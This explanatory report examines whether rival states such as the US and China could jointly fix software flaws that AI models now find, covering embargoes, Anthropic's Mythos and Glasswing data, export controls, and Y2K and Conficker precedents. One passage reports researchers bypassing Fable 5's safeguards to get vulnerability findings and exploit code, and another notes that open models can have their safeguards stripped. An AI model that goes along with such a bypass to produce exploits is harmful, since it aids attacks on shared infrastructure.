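# Joint fixing of AI-found software vulnerabilities by rival states

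## What is a software vulnerability, and how is one fixed when many countries run the code?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should not allow, such as reading another person's messages or switching off a pump. Programmers accidentally create large numbers of these flaws. The United States, China, Russia and other rivals run much of the same software, so a flaw that exposes a power station in one country often exposes power stations in the others. AI systems now find such flaws faster than people can fix them, which raises the question of whether governments that spy on one another could fix some of them together.

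Remediation is the process of getting from a confirmed vulnerability to patched systems in use. In joint remediation, rival states coordinate at least one step. The steps they could coordinate depend on how people fix flaws without government involvement, as they usually do.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that other programs use to scramble their traffic or check signatures. In an advisory of 9 June, OpenSSL (2026) described a serious flaw in how the library checks signed messages. Each message carries a list of the algorithms its sender applied. If an attacker sends a message with an empty list, OpenSSL can release memory that still belongs to the program that called it. When the program uses that memory again, it may crash, and in some programs the attacker may be able to run their own code.

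An exploit is the code or method that uses a vulnerability to attack a system, in this case the malformed message. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker has issued a patch. NIST, in its glossary entry *zero day attack*, ties the term to previously unknown flaws, but the date of the patch matters more, because a maker can know about a flaw for weeks without having a fix ready, and its customers remain exposed during that time.

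Once a flaw is public, it normally has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, an international identifier that engineers in China and the United States can use to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The OpenSSL flaw is CVE-2026-45447. Most large countries also have a national CERT, a computer emergency response team that coordinates incident response and warnings. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does this job in the United States, and CNCERT/CC does it in China.

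### Who does what

The work usually starts when a researcher, at a company, at a university or at home, notices that a program misbehaves. The researcher confirms the flaw, often by building a crude exploit and trying it on a test machine, and then reports it privately to the maker. The maker is a company for commercial software, but may be a few volunteers for open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. The maker checks the report, ranks it against other work, and writes and tests a patch. It then releases the patch with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. Whoever runs the software then has to install the patch.

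The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such cases for decades. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, gives fixed roles to the finder, the reporter (often also the finder), the vendor and the "deployer" who installs the fix. It also lists a coordinator, who may be a national CERT and whom the others bring in only sometimes.

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and publishes the details only after an agreed delay. The embargo is the period when only a chosen group knows about the flaw, and its length varies. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a policy from the AI company Anthropic, gives makers 90 days for flaws the company reports before the end of 2026. For reports from 1 January 2027, the target drops to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, or seven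 if attackers are already using the flaw. Under their *Security Policy*, OpenSSL's maintainers aim to fix high-severity flaws within a month when they control the timing. The signed-message flaw took longer, with the patch coming out 43 days after Thai Duong of the firm Calif, working with Anthropic and its AI model Claude, reported it on 27 April 2026.

An embargo also provides less secrecy than it seems to, because other people can find the same flaw independently. Four parties separately reported another flaw listed in the same June advisory: one in March, one in April, and two on consecutive days in late May. Anyone who found the flaw and chose to use it instead of reporting it would not appear in the advisory.

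Governments are missing from the early steps because they did not write the code and cannot patch it. Every extra party also makes a leak more likely, and an intelligence service that hears of an unpatched flaw could exploit it. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, national response teams are go-betweens that a supplier may choose to use. The researcher and the supplier often settle the publication date between themselves. The agencies more routinely contribute late in the process, by repeating the advisory on their own websites. Some national laws bring the state in sooner.

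Intel told some Chinese companies about Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in its processors, before it told the US government. A Google researcher identified the flaws in June 2017, and Intel planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. According to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, the companies that knew in advance included Microsoft, Amazon, and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Officials at the US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news when the story broke six days early, and the White House's cybersecurity chief said the NSA had not known either. Intel said it had meant to tell the government but ran out of time. The department's first guidance pointed to an advisory stating that only replacing the chip would fully remove the flaws. The department later told users to patch.

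### The same code on both sides

Much of this overlap comes from open-source components. Examples include Linux, the operating system on a large share of the world's servers; OpenSSL; nginx, which delivers web pages; and open62541, which lets industrial machines exchange data. Anthropic lists all four in its public record of projects in which its models have found flaws. Such components are also built into other products. A developer in the mailing-list thread *OpenSSL Security Advisory* complained that a single OpenSSL flaw affects everyone who includes the library in their own releases, including distributors of Node.js and Python, two common programming platforms. A company may therefore run OpenSSL in a dozen places without having chosen it.

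Companies also sell hardware that contains software to customers in many countries. Examples include routers and industrial controllers, which are small computers that do things like open a valve or trip a circuit breaker. These devices are hard to defend. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes espionage groups that target routers and remote-access equipment because such devices usually lack the monitoring software that runs on ordinary computers.

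The overlap has a benefit, because when maintainers repair a shared library, anyone can use the repaired version without negotiating for it. A patch written by an American or a Chinese engineer protects servers in both countries.

But attackers can download the patch too. By comparing the old code with the new, they can see which lines changed, work out what was wrong, and build an exploit for every system still running the old version. In 2022 Jason, a contributor to an open-source security mailing list, argued that once a fix appears in the commit log, the public record of changes to a program, the flaw has in effect already reached "attackers who read commit logs", whatever the date of the official announcement. The list's hosts mostly agree, and generally treat a fix in a public repository as disclosure.

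Makers can reduce this problem a little. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. A maker could also release the fix without mentioning security, but CISA and its partners advise against this because far fewer users install an update when nobody has told them why it matters.

Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before, and attackers often began exploiting them within days of disclosure. Google Cloud puts the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, which means that exploitation begins, on average, a week before the patch exists. For some flaws, then, the patch arrives after the damage has begun, and holding it back would protect nobody. The figure does not show that most flaws are zero-days, because a few that attackers used quietly for months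 could pull the mean below zero.

Defenders are slower to patch some systems than others. Cloud services and phone apps can update most customers quickly. The *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) explains that an embedded device may need new firmware (the software built into the hardware) or even physical replacement, which may not happen quickly or at all. Older software may also have no free patch. OpenSSL's June patch for versions 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 went only to customers with a premium support contract, so the owner of an old machine could read about the flaw but couldn't get a fix for free.

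### One flaw in two power companies

Suppose a power company in Ohio and another in Jiangsu both rely on the same open-source encryption library. It runs on their control-room servers. The gateways that connect their substations to the control room also contain it, because the gateways' maker built it into the firmware. The library, the flaw and the dates below are invented, but the notice periods follow OpenSSL's policy, under which the maintainers usually tell selected operating-system makers two weeks before a release and announce the date publicly one week before.

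| Date (2027) | What happens | Who knows the details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A researcher finds that a malformed certificate makes the library overwrite its own memory | The researcher |
| 3 March | The researcher builds an exploit and takes over a test machine | The researcher's firm |
| 4 March | The firm reports the flaw to the library's maintainers and the embargo begins | The firm and the maintainers |
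| 15 March | The maintainers finish testing a patch | The same |
| 16 March | The maintainers send the patch to selected operating-system makers | These makers as well |
| 23 March | The maintainers announce a security release for 30 March | The same; the public has only a date and a severity |
| 30 March | The maintainers release the patch, the advisory and the CVE record; both national CERTs repeat the warning | Everyone |
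| 31 March | Both companies update their control-room servers | Everyone |
| 2 April | An attacker who compared the two versions has a working exploit | Everyone |
| 20 May | The gateways' maker issues new firmware | Everyone |
| 12 September | Both companies install the firmware during planned maintenance | Everyone |

The operating-system makers had two weeks to prepare, and the control-room servers had the patch two days before the exploit existed. But for 163 days, an attacker with a working exploit could use it against the gateways at either company. Neither government did anything before 30 March, and the longest delay, which came from a hardware maker and two maintenance schedules, was still to come.

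### Four levels of cooperation

The two governments could have done more at several points, and the price in secrets rises the earlier they start.

Under parallel fixing, each state finds and fixes flaws by itself and the patches are open to all, as happens now. Neither side tells the other anything beyond what its patches reveal to everyone, and each can stay silent about flaws it has found but not reported. Parallel fixing is not joint remediation, because the states don't coordinate, but any joint scheme has to improve on it. It works only as long as patches are open to all. Paid support for old versions limits that access, and sanctions may limit it too. CISA and its partners want software makers to accept reports from researchers of any nationality, but concede that sanctions may rule out working with some of them.

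With simultaneous notice, both states learn of a vulnerability when its patch is released. In the example, both national CERTs would receive the advisory at the same minute on 30 March, perhaps with advice on which equipment to patch first. Within one country, the stated goal of CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* is similar: the agency, the maker and the finder should publish simultaneously. Doing the same with a rival would not reveal a secret flaw. Each side would have to name a working contact, though, and if it added its own view of what was urgent, it would hint at what it runs and worries about. Simultaneous notice would save only hours or perhaps a day, but that is worth having when an attacker needs just three days to exploit the flaw.

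Early notice means that both states hear of the vulnerability before its patch is released. If they heard on 16 March, along with the operating-system makers, each would have two weeks in which it knew enough to prepare an attack on the other's power companies, which could not yet install the fix. This is the main danger of early notice, and third countries face it too.

Companies from rival states already share details of unpatched flaws. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* describes private mailing lists whose members include Red Hat, Microsoft, Amazon and ALT Linux, a Russian distribution of Linux. Members receive the details under an embargo of at most 14 days. They may use them only to protect their own users, may not pass them to the rest of their organisation or to customers, and must report and investigate any leak. These members all make operating systems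 and have a patch to prepare. Openwall asks anyone who posts to consider first what the recipients could usefully do before the embargo ends, which is less clear for a national CERT. It could find out which power companies run the affected library and get crews ready, but asking too many questions would reveal the flaw.

Early notice given to a company may also reach that company's government. After the Intel episode, Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, called it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew of Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners. Alibaba's cloud unit said any suggestion that it had shared the information with the authorities was baseless, and Fox Business reported no evidence of misuse. A government that received early notice directly would have the information without needing to monitor such conversations.

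Pooled search would begin before 1 March. The states would look for flaws in agreed software together, or share what their AI systems find. This would require the most from them. Each side would reveal which software it cares about enough to list and something about how good its tools are, and it would hand over flaws that nobody has started to patch. It might also reveal what it held back. If a state with strong AI systems searched the encryption library and reported nothing, and a researcher then found the certificate flaw within a week, the state's partner would wonder whether the search had missed the flaw or the state had withheld it.

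## What has AI changed, and who has the tools?

Ten years ago, two governments searching together would have had few serious flaws to share, because a skilled researcher could spend weeks finding one in a well-maintained program. AI models have made finding flaws much easier, but they have helped much less with the rest of remediation. Anthropic, which has led much of the AI vulnerability research with its models, doesn't offer them in China or Russia.

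### How a model searches code

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws was a by-product of getting better at reasoning about code and working alone. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how it works. A user gives the model a short instruction and access to a program. The model reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests those guesses and returns a report with a working exploit.

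Testing code matters more than reading it, and models that never run the code detect flaws poorly. A model that can run the program can make hundreds of wrong guesses and still find a flaw, because a crash shows which guess was right. This works well for memory errors like the one in OpenSSL's signature check. A missing permission check is harder to catch this way, because the program doesn't crash when it gives someone access to another user's files.

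A working exploit also confirms that the flaw is real. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, and built an exploit that forges certificates. An attacker could use it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), after a month the company and about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

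How far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models is disputed. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the belief that it finds flaws better than other models "just not true" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). Anthropic partly supports his claim, writing that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. It claimed a clearer lead in exploiting flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute saw that lead when it tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed, although the network had no active defenders.

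### Where the work piles up

People have to check the possible flaws that the model reports and patch the real ones. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

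Most of the 90-day embargoes still had weeks left then. But by 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of patches for only 629 of the flaws, about one in eight.

Outsiders have had trouble reconciling these figures. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Garrity also calculated that under 1% of all findings had been fixed, but this is a harsh measure because maintainers had never seen about nine-tenths of them. The complaint about severity ratings is better founded. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

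Even a good vulnerability report takes up a maintainer's time. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying for reports because AI-written ones had overwhelmed it. One described a crash that had never happened, in a function that did not exist. Since then the reports have become much better but no less frequent. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, with better reports taking longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. But the reports rarely include a fix, and several people running the same tools report the same flaw.

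Other projects are under similar strain. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI submissions hit large projects hardest. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of these projects now rank burnout as their top concern. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to patch.

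Companies that own their code can patch it faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. They did not have to negotiate an embargo or wait for volunteers. The backlog is therefore largest in open-source code, which makes up much of the software that rival states share.

People other than the maintainers can do part of the sorting. In one pilot, GitHub and Microsoft sifted thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 reports, which went privately to six open-source projects after checking (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A government could pay for such work. But whoever does the sorting sees the flaws before a patch exists, so a rival state that helped would learn as much as it would from early notice.

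AI also makes it more dangerous to wait before releasing a fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn publicly available clues about a flaw into a working exploit. It used to take a patient expert to interpret a suspicious change in a project's public code. If an agent can do that in an afternoon, an embargo gives less protection, and maintainers have to release fixes sooner without extra help.

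None of this gets patches installed. Anthropic advises network operators to test and install updates faster, and admits that this advice is not new. Updates at a substation may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance shutdown, which an AI model cannot bring forward.

### Thirteen firms with the model

Mosk used the public record of disclosed flaws to measure what access to Mythos Preview changed. The group with access consists of 13 US organisations. Twelve had the model at launch: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation, and Anthropic. IBM joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo down to small router makers, none of which could get the model at any point.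 Adding nine Russian firms, which contributed only ten flaws, did not change the result.

A simple count before and after the launch would mislead, because disclosures might have been rising everywhere. Mosk therefore uses a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change at the firms with access and subtracts the change at the firms without it over the same months. The equation, slightly simplified, is:

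log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model, and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences in size between firms, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect all firms at once. Because the equation uses logarithms, β compares rates of growth. For example, if an American firm with access goes from 20 disclosures a month to 50 (a factor of 2.5) while a Chinese firm without it goes from 4 to 5 (a factor of 1.25), the estimated effect of access is roughly a doubling of disclosures.

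From October 2025 to September 2026, disclosures at the firms with access grew by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms (β = 0.784). Each firm disclosed about 36 more flaws a month, on top of an average of 29. High-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the firms were not inflating their counts with minor flaws. Each firm's own security team went from finding about 4 of the published flaws a month to finding 32.

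The design assumes that without Glasswing both groups would have grown at the same rate. Some checks support this. The groups did not diverge significantly in the months before access, and repeating the analysis with a pretend launch date a year earlier shows no effect.

The data on the Chinese firms are limited, though. Before the launch, these firms averaged 0.6 disclosures a month each, and five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two-thirds of the group's flaws. If the comparison includes only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the rise shrinks to about 90%. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the rise is only about 40%, but that comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have received the model in June. The gap with the Chinese firms was also modest in those first two months.

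Part of the rise also probably reflects AI tools other than Mythos Preview. The firms' own teams account for only about a third of the rise. Most of the rest came through outside reports, and independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview, though some of those reports may have come from one Glasswing partner looking at another's code. A separate count by the research group Epoch AI, covering serious flaws at 21 organisations, also shows a jump around the launch, but it too includes only flaws that became public.

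Mosk found that Glasswing vendors took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a coordinator that records when it contacts each vendor. The estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Four makers of Linux distributions, none with access to the model, still shipped fixes for flaws in these vendors' software in a median of one day.

This can be true even though open-source projects have a backlog. Mosk's data cover flaws that firms have already fixed and disclosed, so any queue would have formed before a flaw entered the data. The 13 firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first month.

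The results on attacks depend on the comparison.

| Outcome at the Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws exploited within one month of disclosure | Down about two-thirds, from 1.4% | No significant change |
| Share exploited within three months | No significant change | Down about two-thirds, from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
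| Number exploited within three months | Too few cases for a reliable estimate | No significant change |

The last row explains most of the others. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed flaws within three months, both before and after the launch. The share exploited fell because the total number disclosed grew. Mythos Preview helped the firms find flaws that attackers were not using, and there is no sign that attackers have since used them. It is unknown whether the firms also removed flaws that attackers would have found later. If they did, the number of zero-days should fall. It has not fallen so far, but attackers had probably developed most of the summer's zero-days before April. Mosk calls the lower share "suggestive rather than established".

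The largest gap in the study is that Mosk can see when a vendor releases a fix but not whether anyone installs it. In the example of the two power companies, this method would record the patch on 30 March but not the 166 days that passed before both companies had updated their gateways. If disclosures increase and installation stays this slow, such companies could even end up worse off, because attackers learn about another vulnerability from each advisory.

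### The PHP case

PHP is a programming language that many websites run on. In October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. Syed and Khan (2026) report in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that AI helped with the research behind the discovery, known as PHP2Shell, and with developing an exploit.

AWS saw attackers try to exploit the flaws before public disclosure but could not be sure that any attempt had worked on a real system. Syed and Khan caution that there is evidence of AI use only by the researchers, not by the attackers.

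Syed and Khan point out that a server process that started before the patch was installed may keep running the old code until someone replaces the process. A national CERT that only counted downloads of the new version would therefore overestimate how many sites were safe.

The early attempts suggest that some attackers knew about the flaws while most site owners did not. From then on, secrecy left those owners unwarned. When some attackers already know about a flaw, a state loses less by giving a rival early notice.

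### Who may use the American models

Anthropic's own rule keeps Chinese defenders away from Mythos. Its terms already excluded users in China and Russia. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in such places, wherever the company operates. Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law can force firms to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, and that such firms could use Claude's answers to train competing models. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China at the time.

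So Huawei, the Russian firms Yandex and Kaspersky, and Lenovo could not join Glasswing, even though Intel had told Lenovo about Meltdown and Spectre before it told the US government. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organisations besides the launch partners in April, and to roughly 150 more, in over 15 countries, on 2 June.

For 18 days in June the US government went much further. On 9 June Anthropic had released two successors to Mythos Preview, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block most hacking work, and Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has fewer of them. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic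 could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the order was prompted by a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and they produced the same results. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but if it is correct, the order withheld no capability from China that a Chinese model did not already have.

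The legal basis was also shaky. The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners from any country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone query a model counts as exporting it, because the user never receives the model itself.

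Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June and wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had returned a few days earlier, but only to US organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic promised officials access to its most capable models before release and agreed to take part in a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers at the government's request, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported.

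Anthropic has made the newest versions easier to get for customers it accepts, but it still bans Chinese and Russian users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, Fable 5.2 is open to all users, and organisations doing defensive security work can apply for Mythos 5.2. At the end of November, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

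Washington's controls now cover access to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against renting restricted chips through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres with advanced American chips need a licence if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule does not mention flaw-finding, but searching millions of lines of code takes a lot of computing, and a Chinese security team that wants to do this with a Chinese model will have fewer places to run it.

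### What Chinese defenders have instead

Chinese firms can use AI models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Z.ai and the security company Qihoo 360. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building working exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 21.4. Britain's AI Security Institute rates GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 as level on cyber tasks with American models from four to seven months earlier.

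Press coverage made the race look closer. Mallett (2026), in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, cited researchers who claimed that GLM-5.2 detects vulnerabilities as well as Mythos does. This claim and the test scores could both be true, because finding a flaw and building an exploit are different skills. The claim also fits Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, and Schneier's doubts about Mythos Preview's lead in finding them. If the claim is right, Chinese defenders can find many of the same flaws but have a harder time proving which ones matter, which means more work for the people who check reports. The scores are already dated, since Anthropic has moved on to Mythos 5.2 and Chinese laboratories have had months to improve.

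Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run GLM-5.2, and a ban on customers cannot prevent this. Fortune (2026) predicted that the June order would push users abroad towards such models, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A Chinese power company can use GLM-5.2 to defend its systems, and American officials cannot switch it off. Attackers can also remove its safeguards and run it without a provider monitoring them.

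Chinese users also gain from the American searches they cannot join, because they can use the patches for shared code. Outside researchers have shifted their work to other code. Mosk estimates that those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese code. They also reported more in Chinese products, though that figure is based on few researchers.

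The gap is widest for Chinese companies' closed-source products, such as router firmware. These companies cannot run Mythos on their products, and Chinese law restricts what they may tell foreigners about a flaw. Families and small businesses far outside China own routers that run this firmware, so excluding its makers harms people in other countries as well as in China.

*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials in Beijing privately worry that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon. Unequal tools would also make a pooled search harder to trust. An American team with Mythos could judge fairly well whether its Chinese partners had shared the vulnerabilities their models were likely to find, but the Chinese team would have no comparable model to check the Americans.

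## What does the record of cooperation between emergency response teams show?

Engineers in rival countries helped one another with computer emergencies long before AI could find software flaws. The best-documented cases range from the Y2K repairs of the late 1990s to a US-Russian agreement of 2013. In these cases, the flaw was already public or an attack was under way when the cooperation began, so neither side had to reveal a secret that the other could have used in an attack.

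### What the teams do for one another

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, paralysed a good part of the early internet. The US government then paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the first computer emergency response team (CERT), now the CERT Coordination Center. Other countries and companies copied the idea, and the teams needed a way to find one another, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) provides. By December 2025 FIRST had more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries. It admits companies as well as national CERTs, and TechNode (2019) listed Cisco, Google, Apple and Alibaba among its members.

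China's national team, CNCERT/CC, dates from 2002. It is a full member of FIRST and helped to found APCERT, an Asia-Pacific group that also includes teams from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Chinese, Japanese and South Korean teams have also held their own yearly meetings. By 2017 CNCERT/CC had partnerships with 211 organisations in 72 countries and regions, though this figure doesn't show how often it communicated with them.

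Much of the communication between teams concerns attacks in progress. Suppose a bank in Osaka discovers a copy of its login page on a server in Guangzhou. The bank tells Japan's team, which writes to CNCERT/CC, which asks the hosting company to take the page down. The Japanese team has no legal power in China, so it depends on someone at CNCERT/CC to respond. Teams also exchange indicators, which are traces of an attack, such as the address of a server that controls malware or the digital fingerprint of an infected file. A team that receives one can search its own networks for the same trace. Teams also pass on warnings about flaws that already have a patch.

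Emergency response teams rarely share unpatched flaws with each other, because researchers usually report them directly to the software makers. A national CERT may step in when a maker doesn't reply or when dozens of makers have built the same code into their products. It then has good reason to tell those makers but little reason to tell a foreign government. Indicators of compromise are safer to share because they are hard to use in an attack, though they reveal something about what the sender can see on its networks.

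### Y2K, a flaw without an attacker

Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 many computers would read the year as "00" and miscalculate or stop. Every country had the flaw, and governments worked on it together. Official representatives of more than 120 countries met at the United Nations in December 1998, and two months later the World Bank paid for a small coordinating office, the International Y2K Cooperation Center. The center's final report (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000) describes a network of national coordinators in over 170 countries.

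The office helped run 45 regional conferences, sent out a bulletin about every ten days, and passed on what the early starters had learned, but it did not repair any code. The early starters' lessons mattered because nobody knew at first which of the chips inside power plants, telephone systems and lifts might depend on a date. The early starters tested them and found serious risks in only a few situations, so the late starters could skip most of the search. In 1996 experts put the cost of repairing business software at $1 to $2 a line and expected it to pass $4 by 1998, but better tools helped bring it down to a few cents.

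Only minor faults followed the Y2K date change. It is hard to say how much credit the cooperation deserves, because countries that had spent little on repairs seemed to do about as well as those that had spent a lot. Critics concluded that much of the money had been wasted. The International Y2K Cooperation Center answered that less computerised countries had less to fix, and that late starters had benefited from cheaper tools and other people's test results. That is plausible, but the Center was defending its own record, and nearly every country took part, so there was no outside group for comparison.

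*The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation* (Bosch, 2017) points out that governments kept cooperating on the Y2K bug through the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir, which might otherwise have made cooperation impossible. The coordinating office said this was because the bug threatened everyone, and a country gained little from repairing its own systems if a foreign supplier's systems then failed.

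Both conditions hold for the flaws that AI now finds in shared software. But Y2K had no attacker, so openness carried little risk. If a Russian gas company admitted that its billing system would fail on 1 January, nobody could use the admission to make it fail in November. The office also found that the confidential databases some industries kept on organisations' readiness were usually no more accurate than public information. A confidential list of unpatched flaws in gas companies would be much more valuable than those databases were.

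The United States and Russia shared far less where Y2K involved military secrets. Officials in both countries feared that a date fault in an early-warning system might falsely report a missile attack, leaving six to ten minutes to decide on a response. In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to watch for false alarms together. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000), Russia withdrew when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 and returned in September after considerable American prodding. The war in Kosovo did not interrupt the civilian part of the Y2K effort.

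From 30 December 1999, crews of three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators sat together in a $4.5 million centre in Colorado Springs. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reports that all the electronic warning data came from the American side, although Russia could pass on information by telephone. The two sides had agreed to share only seven facts about any launch, including the time of liftoff, the direction and the place of impact. Russia also dropped an earlier plan to host American officers in return.

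The crews saw no false alarms, but they did see three short-range Russian missiles on their way to Chechnya. The two governments planned a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

Some analysts told the newspaper that Russia was hiding how far its warning system had decayed since Soviet times. If they were right, Russia, the weaker party, held back because its data would have exposed the decay. A state with poor AI tools might refuse a pooled search for the same reason, even if it would gain more from the results than its partner.

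### Conficker and the .cn domains

The closest precedent for American and Chinese engineers dealing with a software flaw together is the response to the Conficker worm. On 23 October 2008 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows that let an attacker take over a computer without a password. On 21 November the worm began to infect machines whose owners had not installed the patch. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Millions of counterfeit copies of Windows could not get it.

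The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of computers under an attacker's remote control. Each machine used a formula to generate a list of 250 web addresses a day and tried to contact them for orders. The worm's author could generate the same list and needed to register only one address on it to send those orders. Researchers recovered the formula by analyzing the worm's code, so they could work out each day's list in advance and register or block every address before the author did. They could also direct the infected machines to a "sinkhole", a server that only records which machines contact it.

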